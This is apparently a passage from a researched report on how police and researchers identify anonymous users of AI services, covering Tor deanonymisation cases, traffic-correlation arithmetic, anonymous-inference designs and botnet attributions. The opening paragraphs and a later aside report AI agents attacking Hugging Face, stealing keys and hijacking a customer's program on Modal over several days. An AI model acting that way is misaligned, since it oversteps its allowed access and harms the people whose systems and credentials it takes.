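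Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but not about this set of links, which had been public for more than two months. Unlike investigators in July, the researchers had OpenAI's admission of responsibility and knew what its server was. They started looking after learning that OpenAI's agents had also tried to use a product made by the researchers' company in June. If the operator had been an unknown criminal, the same links would still have exposed the scripts and the stolen keys, but would have identified the criminal only if the code contained something recognisable.

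Modal's records might have led to the network from which the agents connected, but the program they took over on Modal belonged to a customer. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had set up the program and labelled it CyberGym. Although OpenAI and Hugging Face were cooperating, the public account still did not name the person whose program the agents had used as their base.

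## Onion-routed requests and how Tor users have been identified

If a criminal had run the July intrusion, the address in the logs might have belonged to a Tor relay, whose operator usually cannot tell police where the traffic came from. More than two million people use Tor, some of them to get around censorship in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to *Dark web* (Linow and Muno, 2024). Police have still identified many Tor users, mostly through evidence that onion routing does not hide.

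### What each relay and the AI provider can see

When someone opens an ordinary website through Tor, their software normally chooses three relays and encrypts the data once for each. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the rest. The last one, called the exit relay, removes the final layer and passes the data to the website. Sophos, a security company, warns that the exit relay's operator can read anything the website does not encrypt itself. The large AI services encrypt their connections, so the operator could see that somebody was using ChatGPT but not what they asked.

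| Who is watching | User's network address | Destination | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's internet company | Yes | No, only that the user is connected to Tor | No |
| Entry relay | Yes | No | No |
| Middle relay | No | No | No |
| Exit relay | No | Yes | Not if the service encrypts its connections |
| AI provider | No, only the exit relay's | Yes | Yes |

All five can also record when data passed and how much. Investigators with such records from both ends of a connection can try to match them, which is called traffic correlation.

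Tor can also hide the destination. An onion service is a website or other service reachable only within the Tor network. The visitor and the service each connect through their own relays, so neither learns the other's IP address and there is no exit relay. Most of the well-known criminal cases involve onion services.

An AI provider learns much more about an anonymous visitor than most websites do, because it receives the whole conversation. Tor also does not remove the provider's account and payment records, so researchers have tried to design systems that need neither a name nor a network address.

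### funion, a design for anonymous inference

*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (Liao, 2025) describes one such system, funion, which would run on a mix network called Echomix. A mix network uses layered encryption, as Tor does, but is also designed to defeat traffic correlation. All packets are the same size, each relay holds a packet for a random time before passing it on, and users' software sends packets constantly, even when users have no data to send.

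A funion request has five steps, and all the messages travel through the mix network:

1. The user's software encrypts the prompt and leaves it on storage servers, at an address that looks random.
2. It sends a compute node, the machine that will run the model, one key for reading the prompt and another for writing the answer to a new address.
3. The compute node fetches the prompt.
4. It runs the model and stores the answer.
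5. The user's software collects the answer.

The compute node never communicates directly with the user. It releases answers only at fixed intervals, because the time a model takes could otherwise reveal something about the request.

Liao measures the protection by what an observer of the whole network could achieve. The observer sees two prompts and two answers and has to guess which answer belongs to which prompt. Their advantage, ε, is how far they do better than a coin toss. Liao shows that

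ε ≤ 4ε_E + δ

where ε_E is the same observer's advantage against a single Echomix exchange and δ is their advantage in linking two storage records. If both are negligible, so is ε. The result depends on the assumption that the compute node does not collude with the servers storing the same job.

Liao also works out what pairs of dishonest participants could learn. If the user's entry point to the network colluded with the storage servers, they could compare who was online with when someone read a particular record, and over many days they might guess whose record it was. If the entry point colluded with the compute node, they could tell that a certain user had sent a job of a certain size. Liao treats this as a leak about how much the user asks for, but the compute node also reads the prompt, so a confident match would seem to reveal what that user asked.

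The compute node can read the prompt. Liao leaves this problem to future work and suggests that it might allow monitoring for harmful content without identifying users. Police who searched a compute node could therefore find a harmful prompt without learning who sent it.

The anonymity would slow responses and use more bandwidth. Liao estimates that the five exchanges would add about nine seconds to each request. A short question and answer with a 70-billion-parameter model would take 13 seconds instead of about 4, and a 2,000-token answer would take 48 seconds instead of 39. Each user's software would send about 6.7 gigabytes a day even when idle. Liao calculated these figures without having built the system, and the paper does not settle how to pay the people who would run the nodes.

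### What people use now

No public evidence suggests that anyone runs funion as a service, but simpler systems with a similar aim exist. LLM-Tor is a small project on GitHub that relays prompts to AI companies. prince776 explains in *LLM-Tor* that customers buy credits under their own identity and exchange them for tokens that the operator signs without seeing them, a method called a blind signature. Customers later use the tokens over Tor, and the operator can check that a token is genuine but can't tell who bought it.

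The project's page does not give the number of users. The project acknowledges that the AI company can still log the content, and it describes a way to stop abuse. Each customer also gets a permanent token and a monthly one, so the operator can tell when two requests came from the same person, and ban that person, without learning a name.

Several commercial services offer a weaker form of anonymity to far more people. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, including Brave's Leo and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai. These services remove the user's network address and pass the prompt on, much as a VPN does for web traffic, and users have to trust them not to keep records. On the Brave podcast *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, doctoral students Ken Liu and Erik Chi discussed their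 Open Anonymity Project, which lets people prove things about themselves online without revealing who they are. PlanetServe, a research system that runs models across many people's machines, also tries to hide who sent a prompt.

All these systems leave the prompt readable to whoever runs the model, and Pham and colleagues tested how well the text alone can identify its author. They took more than 175,000 real conversations from over 25,000 users and treated the oldest three quarters as having authors known to the provider and the newest quarter as anonymous. A language model converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. The simplest attack assigned each anonymous conversation to the author of the known conversation with the most similar embedding.

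The attack's success depended heavily on the kind of conversation. Among programmers working with coding agents, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of the users the provider already knew. That test included only about 30 people, and programmers often return to the same project. Among general chatbot users, the figure was at most about 10 per cent, in tests with 500 to 1,500 known people each. Using software to rewrite the prompts and disguise who wrote them made very little difference.

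Pham and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly claimed to recognise at most 10 per cent of people the provider had never seen before. Suppose that 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers, all ordinary chatbot users, switch to an anonymous service. The attack would correctly name about 100 of the known users and wrongly name about 100 of the strangers. It would also confuse some known users with each other, so fewer than half of the names it gave would be right.

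The researchers had more success grouping conversations by author without naming anyone. Their groupings scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each group contains all of one author's conversations and no one else's. Random guessing scored 0.1 to 0.3. A provider might use such groups to find more requests from someone it had already caught, but it would have to check each request.

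### Traffic timing and telephone-company records

The best-documented case of police defeating Tor's own protection comes from Germany, where the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) investigated Boystown, a dark-web platform for child sexual abuse material, between 2019 and 2021. One administrator, whom the German press calls Andreas G., used Ricochet, a chat program in which every user's computer acts as an onion service, so his computer was reachable inside Tor whenever he was online.

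The BKA monitored Tor relays for long periods and compared the timing of data packets. Watching more relays raises the chance that a suspect's connection passes through one of them. This allowed the BKA to identify the entry relays that Andreas G. used. According to Paganini (2024), in *Tor Project responded to claims that law enforcement can de-anonymize Tor users*, a Frankfurt court then ordered the telephone company Telefónica to determine which customers of its o2 brand were connecting to those relays. Police arrested him in North Rhine-Westphalia, and in December 2022 a court sentenced him to several years in prison.

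The method became public in September 2024, when journalists from the German programmes Panorama and STRG_F reported on documents that recorded four successful timing analyses in this one investigation. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains Tor, had not seen the documents. In its reply, *Is Tor still safe to use?*, isabela and pavel (2024) wrote that they believed police had identified one user of a long-retired version of Ricochet. That version lacked the protection against discovery of a user's entry relay that Ricochet's maintained successor has had since June 2022.

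They also said two circumstances had made the last step quick. Police could tell when the suspect was online because his onion service was available at those times, and few other people were using the same entry relay. In October, after a report that the method had also worked against newer onion services, the Tor Project added that it could not confirm whether the affected service had the protection but thought it probably did not.

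Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, did see the documents and concluded that police had repeatedly succeeded with timing analysis over several years. His account and the Tor Project's differ on how often police had succeeded, and outsiders cannot settle that without the documents. They agree more about who was at risk. Marx told Linow and Muno that he saw no evidence of a danger to people who only browse with Tor, and that the known successes concerned onion services and messengers built on them. According to SecurityWeek's *Tor Responds to Reports of German Police Deanonymizing Users*, the Tor Project stressed that such attacks need long-lasting connections.

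The Tor Project's *Tor Vanguards Specification* reflects the same difference, describing full protections for long-lived onion services and lighter ones for short-lived services and their visitors.

The journalists called these the first documented timing analyses on Tor, but there was an earlier, similar case in the US. In 2016 a federal judge confirmed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had obtained the network address of a man accused of helping to run the drug market Silk Road 2.0. They found it in 2014 while studying Tor for the US Defense Department, and the FBI then subpoenaed it from them. In both cases, somebody had to watch part of the network while the suspect was using it.

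### How often a traffic match is right

Academic researchers have measured traffic correlation more systematically. In 2018 Milad Nasr, Alireza Bahramali and Amir Houmansadr published DeepCorr, a neural network that learned how Tor alters the timing and size of packets. They visited popular websites through the live Tor network, recorded the traffic entering and leaving it, and used DeepCorr to match the recordings. With about 900 packets from each connection, roughly 900 kilobytes of data, DeepCorr was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method.

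The researchers in that test had recordings of both ends of the connections they wanted to match, whereas police would first have to obtain them. Police might also have far more connections to compare, and each comparison is another chance of a false match.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10,000 people were using Tor when a harmful request arrived, and that one of them sent it. A correlation test finds the true sender 96 per cent of the time and wrongly matches an innocent person 0.1 per cent of the time. (These rates are illustrative and do not come from a single experiment.) Then:

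- the expected number of correct matches is 1 × 0.96 = 0.96
- the expected number of false matches is 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10
- the chance that any one match is right is 0.96 / (0.96 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent

If police searched the home of everyone the test matched, about ten out of eleven searches would target innocent people. The table shows how this share changes with the number of candidates and the false-match rate.

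| Candidates | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Reducing the number of candidates a hundredfold helps as much as making false matches a hundred times rarer. The calculation also assumes that the sender is among the candidates. If there is only a 50 per cent chance of that, because the sender may be a customer of an internet company that kept no records, the 9 per cent falls to about 5 per cent.

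A match is therefore a reason to look for independent evidence. If a second test with the same error rates matched the same person, the chance that they were the sender would rise from 9 to about 99 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two tests of the same evening's traffic might both pick out a neighbour who happened to be downloading at the same times. A message on the suspect's computer or a purchase in their name would be better corroboration, because it could not be wrong for the same reason.

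Later research has tried to reduce false matches. In 2022 Se Eun Oh and colleagues published DeepCoFFEA, which divides each connection into short windows and decides whether two recordings match by a vote across the windows. When tuned to produce few false matches, it found 93 per cent of the true ones, compared with at most 13 per cent for earlier methods.

Website fingerprinting, a related technique, has performed less well in realistic tests. It tries to recognise the site a user is visiting from the pattern of traffic recorded at the user's end only. In 2022, Giovanni Cherubin, Rob Jansen and Carmela Troncoso tested it on genuine Tor traffic collected at an exit relay, instead of visits made by researchers for the purpose. It was more than 95 per cent accurate at recognising five popular sites, but less than 80 per cent accurate with 25. They concluded that monitoring more than a small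 set of sites this way was probably not feasible.

### A small anonymity set: the Harvard bomb hoax

The German police could narrow down the candidates because few people were using the same entry relay. At Harvard in 2013, investigators did not need traffic correlation because there were already few candidates.

On the morning of 16 December, during final exams, several people at Harvard received emails claiming there were bombs in campus buildings. The sender had used Tor and a free service that supplies temporary email addresses. The FBI traced the emails to Tor but could not have traced the connection any further back.

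The emailed threat emptied exam halls, which suggested that the sender was somebody at Harvard. The university checked the records of its wireless network, which required users to log in, and found that a second-year student had connected to Tor in the hours before the emails arrived. The FBI interviewed the student that evening. He admitted sending the emails and said he had wanted to avoid an exam.

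The network records showed only that the student had been using Tor at about the time the emails were sent. If, say, 20 people on campus had done so, each would have had a 5 per cent chance of being the sender before investigators looked at anything else. Without his confession, the FBI would have needed his laptop or some other evidence to prove the case. Because investigators could guess where the sender was, the anonymity set was the people using Tor on one university's network, not Tor's millions of users.

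### A seized site: Playpen

People who used Playpen, a child abuse forum run as an onion service, were vulnerable because the FBI controlled the site. Its operator had misconfigured the server, which left its real network address visible, and a foreign police force passed the address to the FBI. The FBI seized the server in February 2015 and then ran the forum for about two weeks from a government facility in Virginia.

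During that time, under a warrant, the FBI sent code to the computers of people who logged in. The code made each computer send its real network address to the FBI outside Tor. The FBI collected more than 8,000 addresses in 120 countries. It could then subpoena internet companies for the names of US subscribers, get warrants to search their homes, and look for illegal images on their devices. By May 2017 it had counted about 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad.

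This evidence was much stronger than a traffic match, because the address came from the visitor's own computer while it was logged in to the forum. An address still identifies only a household or an internet connection, so prosecutors relied on what police found on the devices. A single magistrate in Virginia had authorised the operation's searches of computers worldwide, and several courts found that this broke the federal rules of the time. Most of them admitted the evidence anyway because the agents had acted in good faith.

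In one case in Washington state, the defence asked to examine the FBI's code to check whether it had done only what the FBI described. The judge agreed that the defence needed to see it, but the government refused to hand it over, so the judge excluded the evidence that the FBI had obtained with it. In March 2017 prosecutors dropped the charges, explaining that they had to choose between disclosing classified information and dismissing the case. Investigators can therefore find a suspect with a reliable technique but fail to convict that person if the state will not let the defence examine it.

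### The operator's own mistakes: Silk Road

Silk Road was an onion service where people bought and sold drugs from 2011 until the FBI shut it down in October 2013. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, ran it under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. In its first weeks, he advertised it on ordinary web forums under the username altoid. Some months later, he used the same username to look for a computer expert on a Bitcoin forum and asked applicants to write to an email address that contained his full name. In 2013 Gary Alford, a US tax investigator, found the posts through web searches.

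Investigators also found and copied the site's server in Iceland. The FBI said a fault in the site's login page had exposed the server's address, but some security researchers did not believe this. The strongest evidence came from Ulbricht's laptop, which agents seized in a San Francisco library while he was logged in as the site's administrator. It contained a journal and chat records.

The Columbia Journalism Review blamed Ross Ulbricht's downfall on his own missteps. It reported that former visitors to his site, Silk Road, worried about whether Tor was still safe, and that Tor's co-founder Roger Dingledine responded in a blog post. Tor's developers had seen no evidence that anyone had broken the network. Ulbricht's forum posts would have led investigators to him however well Tor worked, because he wrote them before he had any reason to be careful.

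### Records from seized markets: Operation TorNado

Police have identified the largest numbers of Tor users by seizing dark web markets and searching their records. German authorities seized one market's servers and arrested its alleged operator, which gave investigators around the world a large amount of evidence, according to Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. Europol compiled the evidence into files on the main targets, and police later arrested 150 sellers and buyers in Europe and the United States. Operation RapTor used the same method and led to 270 arrests in ten countries (Paganini, 2025, *Operation RapTor led to the arrest of 270 dark web vendors*).

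The latest and largest is Operation TorNado, which Europol and the US authorities announced in November 2026. Between May 2025 and October 2026, police in 14 countries arrested 354 people, 132 of them in the United States. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) reports that investigators pursued people who had traded on five markets that were already offline (Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door), or through forums, single-seller shops and encrypted messengers.

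The investigation started with records from the seized markets. Police used them to identify buyers as well as sellers, and former customers of a closed market can still face prosecution, according to Frank's *Darknet-Razzia* (2026). Europol's analysts also traced cryptocurrency payments, and police searched hundreds of houses. There was also physical evidence against at least some suspects. US prosecutors allege that two brothers in Florida sold counterfeit painkillers under one seller's name, and investigators connected the business to more than 1,000 parcels sent to 49 states, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Operation TorNado Nets 354 Arrests and $234 Million* (2026).

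In King's *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (2026), an FBI unit chief says that investigators are pursuing major targets as well as street-level dealers. Still, the operation was selective. Archetyp alone had about 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users, according to Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025). Even if all 354 people had used Archetyp, they would be about six in every 10,000 of its users. The announcements do not give the number of other people police identified but decided not to arrest, or the number they could not identify.

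### What carries over to AI requests

Playpen, Silk Road, the drug markets and Andreas G.'s chat program were services that stayed reachable inside Tor for long periods, so police had time to find them, watch them or take them over. Someone who sends a few prompts to a hosted model through Tor runs no service and may be connected for only a few minutes. The German method would be hard to use against that person, because police would have to be watching the right relays at that moment or find an internet company that had kept records of its customers' Tor connections.

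Police would have one advantage over the BKA, which had to collect its own timing data. An AI provider that logs requests already knows when each one arrived and how long the answer was. If the internet company's records were good enough, police could compare them with the provider's logs. But the 10,000-candidate calculation would apply again, and a short exchange would give police less data to match than a long one.

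AI agents can work for days, which could make Tor users easier to identify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for more than four days. An agent that used a hosted model through Tor for that long would produce many separate periods of traffic, and a person who was online during all of them would stand out. The BKA had a similar advantage when it could see whenever Andreas G. was connected. No published case has tested this method on AI traffic, though, and tracing an agent on a rented server would lead first to the hosting company.

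Seizure can also be used against the businesses that sit between users and AI companies. A court can order an AI company to hand over its logs, so police don't need to seize its servers, but the logs may name only the service that forwarded the request. Police could then seize that service's servers. Microsoft took a similar approach when it asked a court to let it seize the infrastructure of a group reselling stolen access to its models. If the service kept each customer's prompts, as drug markets kept each buyer's orders, a seizure could expose all its customers at once.

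LLM-Tor would offer investigators much less. Its operator could hand over a list of people who had bought credits, but the blind signatures prevent anyone from using the tokens to match a buyer to a prompt. A short list would still be useful. If only 30 people had bought credits in the months before a harmful request, investigators might know enough about the crime to rule most of them out, as they did at Harvard.

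The Playpen method is harder to apply to AI services. Police would have to use the service's answers to make a user's computer reveal its address, so they would need to either ask an innocent company to attack one of its own users or run an AI service themselves. There appears to be no public case of either.

Of the methods used to identify Tor users, looking for their mistakes transfers best to AI, because people have so many opportunities to make them when talking to a chatbot. Ulbricht gave himself away in a few forum posts. The Iranian propagandists whose accounts Anthropic closed named their towns, institutions and jobs in their prompts, and the dark-web administrator in the Maine case repeated distinctive prompts to undercover agents. None of these clues depended on a network address, so Tor would not have hidden them. If an anonymous service lets its operator link all of one customer's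 requests, a single careless prompt could identify who wrote the others, provided somebody had kept the text.

The drug cases also had evidence from deliveries, which AI requests usually lack, because a seller has to post the drugs and a buyer has to receive them. A model's answer arrives over the same hidden connection as the question. If the answer is a fraudulent email, the offender still has to collect the money, which may expose them. If it is an abusive image they only keep, or advice they act on much later, the request may be the only event anyone could have recorded.

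## AI run across many machines, and how botnet operators were found

A harmful AI request may never reach a company's servers, because people can run a model on machines that belong to volunteers, or to strangers who don't know their machines are in use. Police have faced a similar problem for two decades with botnets, which are networks of compromised devices that one operator controls. They have identified several botnet operators, but rarely from the compromised devices alone.

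Distributed AI takes three main forms, which leave different records. In split inference, several machines each run part of one model. In networks such as PlanetServe, users' machines pass a request along until it reaches a volunteer's machine that runs the whole model. People can also use a model server that its owner has left open to the internet.

### One model split between several machines

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes a new list and passes it on. One machine might hold layers 0 to 15 and the next layers 16 to 31. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the numbers have to pass through all the machines.

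Petals, a volunteer network that researchers launched in 2022, runs language models across many machines. The user's own computer turns the prompt into numbers, sends them through the volunteers' machines and turns the result back into text. It connects to those machines directly, so each volunteer could record the user's network address and when the user was active. No volunteer receives the prompt as text, but the developers of Petals warn that whoever holds the model's first layers can work it out from the numbers. In *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, Wang, Li and colleagues write that splitting a model does not guarantee confidentiality, because the numbers that pass between machines can retain information about the prompt.

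Police who found the volunteer whose machine ran the model's first layers might obtain the prompt and the user's address, but only if the volunteer had saved them. Volunteers have little reason to do so.

Networks of this kind also keep shared lists that describe the machines, not the users. Petals has a public status page that identifies each server by an ID. People need the page to see which models work, because a model is available only when volunteers hold at least one copy of every part (Kalavai, *Public Petals Swarm*). In *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the machines jointly maintain a directory. Each machine enters an ID and its memory capacity when it joins, then updates its speed every second or two. When a machine leaves, its entries expire. An investigator who arrived a week after a harmful request could learn which machines were online at the time only if somebody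 had been copying the directory.

An ID also does not establish who a participant is. Wang and colleagues point out that a self-generated key gives a participant only a stable pseudonym, and one person can generate many keys.

Mesh LLM, a project from the payments company Block, would offer investigators more evidence. According to Block's *Mesh LLM*, the software splits a model only if it doesn't fit on one machine. Otherwise it sends the whole request to a machine that can run the model, and that machine handles the prompt and answer as ordinary text. Every node has a public key, a long number that identifies it, and connects directly to other nodes where it can (McKelvey, 2026, *Mesh LLM*). The owner of the machine that ran the model could therefore have the requester's key and network address as well as the prompt.

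Mesh LLM has no central server, but the project runs two relays for nodes that can't reach each other directly. A relay has to know the addresses of the two nodes it connects. According to the project's website, public groups of machines also advertise themselves through Nostr, an open messaging network. Private groups use invitation tokens, so whoever issued the invitations may know the members personally.

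### How fast split models run

Network delay limits how widely people can spread a model. Suppose four machines each run part of it, and a message between any two takes 40 milliseconds. Each new token needs four messages, because the last machine's result has to return to the first. Those messages take 160 milliseconds, so the model can't write more than about six tokens a second, however fast the machines are. If a message took 5 milliseconds, the limit would be 50 tokens a second.

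Designers therefore keep the machines close together. Parallax places the layers of each copy of a model within one region and prefers to use few machines. When Mesh LLM splits a model, it picks the nearest machines and excludes any with a delay above 80 milliseconds. This helps investigators a little, since the machines that handled a request are likely to be few and may all be in the same country, though the user could still be anywhere.

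The published speeds come from small systems:

- Petals has reported up to six tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is fast enough for a chat but slow for a long document.
- Tong and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model on seven machines. At best, the full-precision version completed 0.40 requests a second, or about 1,440 an hour, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system. They describe the machines as volunteer nodes, but they had set them up in data centres, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds.
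- In a Hacker News discussion that tionis (2026) started, a Mesh LLM developer reported about 10 tokens a second from GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its July investigation. The developer had split it between two Apple desktop computers in a home laboratory, and expected splits to work well within a city but not very fast across the world.

Block's project page does not give a user count for Mesh LLM. When someone on Hacker News asked how Mesh LLM would keep prompts private from other nodes, the developer replied that they had no good answer yet and suggested using a private group of trusted people.

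Institutions may use shared computing more than strangers do. *OpenTela* (2026), from a team that includes researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Cambridge, is about serving models on research clusters under different administrations. Each of these clusters has a known owner, who would be much easier to ask for records than an anonymous volunteer.

### PlanetServe: a whole request on a stranger's machine

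Fang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *PlanetServe*, propose a network in which volunteers each run a complete model and the users' own computers hide who is asking. New users register their network address and public key with a committee of servers. The designers expect recognised bodies, such as university research teams, to run these. Users then download a signed list of the other users and of the model nodes, the machines that run models. A request takes four steps:

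1. The user's software picks three other users from the list and builds an onion-routed path through them. The last of the three becomes a proxy, which will deal with the model node on the user's behalf. The software repeats this until it has at least four proxies.
2. It encrypts the prompt and cuts it into four pieces, any three of which are enough to recover it.
3. It sends one piece along each path. The proxies forward the pieces to a model node, together with the proxies' own addresses.
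4. The model node reassembles the prompt, runs the model and returns the answer in four pieces through the same proxies.

PlanetServe's committee or any of its users could give police a list of members and their addresses. PlanetServe hides only which member sent a given prompt. The committee may divide the list by region, but only when a region has enough users to hide the sender, for example more than 1,000. If police had no other evidence, the anonymity set would be everyone on the list.

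The model node can read the prompt and the answer, and it knows the proxies' addresses. PlanetServe also has an optional mode in which the model runs in a sealed part of the chip that the machine's owner can't inspect. In that mode, the owner could give investigators only the proxies' addresses. This protection slowed responses by less than 1 per cent in the researchers' tests, so speed would not be much of a reason to avoid it.

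To trace the user from the proxies, police would have to follow the relays' records. Each relay stores the addresses of its two neighbours on the path, so the proxy's record leads to the middle relay, the middle relay's record to the first relay, and the first relay's record to the user. Police need to complete only one of the four paths. The table gives their chance of doing so if each relay has the same chance, independent of the others, of still having its record when police ask.

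| Chance that each relay still has its record | Chance that one particular path leads to the user | Chance that at least one of four does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 41% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 3% |

A relay needs these records only while the path is in use, and its owner can leave the network at any time, so an investigation that starts weeks later would probably be nearer the bottom row. Police would also have to persuade or compel each owner in turn to hand over records, possibly in several countries.

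Fang and colleagues tested a different threat, in which dishonest nodes work together while a request is under way. They simulated 10,000 nodes and scored anonymity from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible protection. With 5 per cent of the nodes dishonest, PlanetServe scored slightly higher than ordinary onion routing, at 0.965 compared with 0.954.

The system is still a prototype. Fang and colleagues presented it in 2026 at NSDI, a leading conference on networked systems. They ran it on 16 model nodes in a public cloud, eight with an 8-billion-parameter model and eight with a 14-billion-parameter one, and added artificial delays to imitate the internet. They showed that the design can work at that scale, but have not reported a public network of users.

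### Servers that their owners left open

Many more machines are available to strangers by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

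Far fewer servers were available at any one time. The scans detected 36 per cent of the servers only once. About 23,000 of them, or 13 per cent, appeared in more than 100 observations and accounted for 76 per cent of all observations. A group of 5,000 capable servers was online 87 per cent of the time on average. Home internet connections can change their network address, so some computers may also have been counted more than once.

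SentinelLABS warns that criminals can use these servers to write spam or disinformation while the owner pays for the electricity. Its scan did not measure how often this happens. It found at least 201 servers whose standing instructions removed the model's safety restrictions, but did not establish who wrote those instructions or why.

The researchers could not classify the type of network for 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method. SentinelLABS treats this share of the infrastructure as effectively anonymous. Police with legal powers may still be able to identify the owners, because an internet or hosting company supplies each connection and may know its customer. The missing information is a bigger obstacle for a security researcher who wants to warn the owner but has no contact address.

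Finding the server's owner would identify the wrong person, as with Karen in Lin's example. Ollama normally logs the address and time of each request but not the prompt, so the owner might be able to supply an address to trace next. There is no committee or member list, and the people who write the software don't receive the requests.

| | Machine that ran the model | Machines that passed traffic on | Shared list or coordinator | Known scale |
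|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split inference | User's address, and sometimes the prompt | In Mesh LLM, a relay knows the two nodes it connects | IDs and speeds of the machines | Small tests; volunteer networks of unknown size |
| PlanetServe | Prompt and answer unless hardware hides them; proxies' addresses | Neighbours' addresses | Every user's address and key | 16-node prototype |
| Open server | Requester's address, if the log survives | None, unless the user adds some | None | 175,108 servers over 293 days; amount of misuse unknown |

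Most of these entries describe what somebody could record. Apart from the member lists, an investigator would depend on the habits of individual owners.

### Botnets: from the victims' devices to the command servers

Botnet investigators have long had to work with machines whose owners don't know they are being misused. In September 2024 the FBI took control of a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, including home routers and cameras, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using to disguise where their traffic came from (US Justice Department, *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*). The FBI treated the owners as victims. It asked internet companies to notify their customers because, according to the Justice Department, it often had an address but no direct contact with the person behind it.

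Investigators identified the operator from the servers that managed the devices. US agencies reported that somebody had run these servers from China Unicom addresses in Beijing, and that the same addresses had connected to other systems used to break into US organisations. They named Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, as the operator. This evidence links the management of the botnet to the break-ins, which evidence from the home routers alone could not have done.

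The company was beyond the reach of US police, and identifying it did not end its activities. Woollacott (2026) reports in *US seizes vulnerability scanning and spear phishing tools used by China-sponsored hackers* that in October 2026, US authorities seized tools for finding vulnerable systems and sending targeted phishing emails, and again linked them to Integrity Technology Group. A month earlier, the authorities had disrupted two similar Chinese systems, QScan and QTRouter. According to Uren (2026) in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, an FBI affidavit connects the group behind those systems to another private company, in Nanjing.

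Police can take over a botnet's servers without catching its leader, as happened with Emotet. Emotet began as malware for stealing bank details and became a service that installed other criminals' malware, including programs that led to ransomware attacks. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of its servers and redirected infected computers to machines the police controlled. Ukrainian police arrested two people suspected of keeping the servers running. In April, German police used their control of the network to remove the malware from the computers that were still infected.

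By November 2021, Emotet's operators had rebuilt it by sending new copies to computers already infected with TrickBot, another botnet's malware. In 2024, an international police operation was still asking the public to help identify Emotet's suspected leader, known online as Odd. The seized servers had exposed the network and some of the people who maintained it, but evidently had not provided enough information to catch its leader.

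Police have sometimes pursued a botnet's servers and its suspected operators at the same time. In March 2026, US authorities disrupted the command servers of four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against people alleged to run them, according to the US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The botnets had compromised more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), and the devices' owners did not have to know anything about the suspects.

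### Reused identities: Mirai

Mirai infected cameras, routers and other household devices in 2016 and used them to flood websites with traffic. One of its first major targets was journalist Brian Krebs's website. At the end of September, a user called Anna-senpai published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. Anyone could then build a botnet with it, so finding the code on a computer or in an attack was no longer good evidence that its authors were responsible.

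The main author, Paras Jha, had intended this effect. According to his plea agreement, he published the code so that he and the other authors would have a plausible excuse if police found a copy on their computers. This failed because other evidence did not depend on who had the code. In January 2017, Krebs published an investigation that connected Anna-senpai with Jha. He drew on a long feud between companies that protected Minecraft servers from attacks, one of which Jha helped to run, and compared the programming skills Anna-senpai had listed on the forum with those on Jha's LinkedIn page.

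Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman pleaded guilty in a federal court in Alaska at the end of 2017, so no jury had to decide how strong the evidence was. They later helped the FBI with other cases, and in 2018 a judge sentenced them to five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service.

Publishing Mirai's code did make other people's attacks harder to attribute. In October 2016, an attack with a botnet built on Mirai hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. Mirai's creators were not responsible, and a person who had been a minor at the time pleaded guilty in 2020. Criminals were still using the code ten years after its release. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links variants of Mirai to devices in a botnet that the FBI disrupted in July 2026.

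Having a copy of an open-weight model proves very little, as was true of Mirai after its code was published. But Jha had built a reputation under one name over months and had business rivals who were willing to talk to a journalist. Someone who downloads a model and uses it alone leaves no such reputation or witnesses.

### Subscriptions and sales: 911 S5 and NetNut

The 911 S5 botnet sold access to other people's internet connections. People installed free VPN programs that secretly turned their Windows computers into relays for customers' traffic. A website or AI provider would then see the IP address of an ordinary household. Feiner reports more than 19 million infected IP addresses in *US arrests man allegedly behind enormous botnet that enabled cyberattacks and fraud*.

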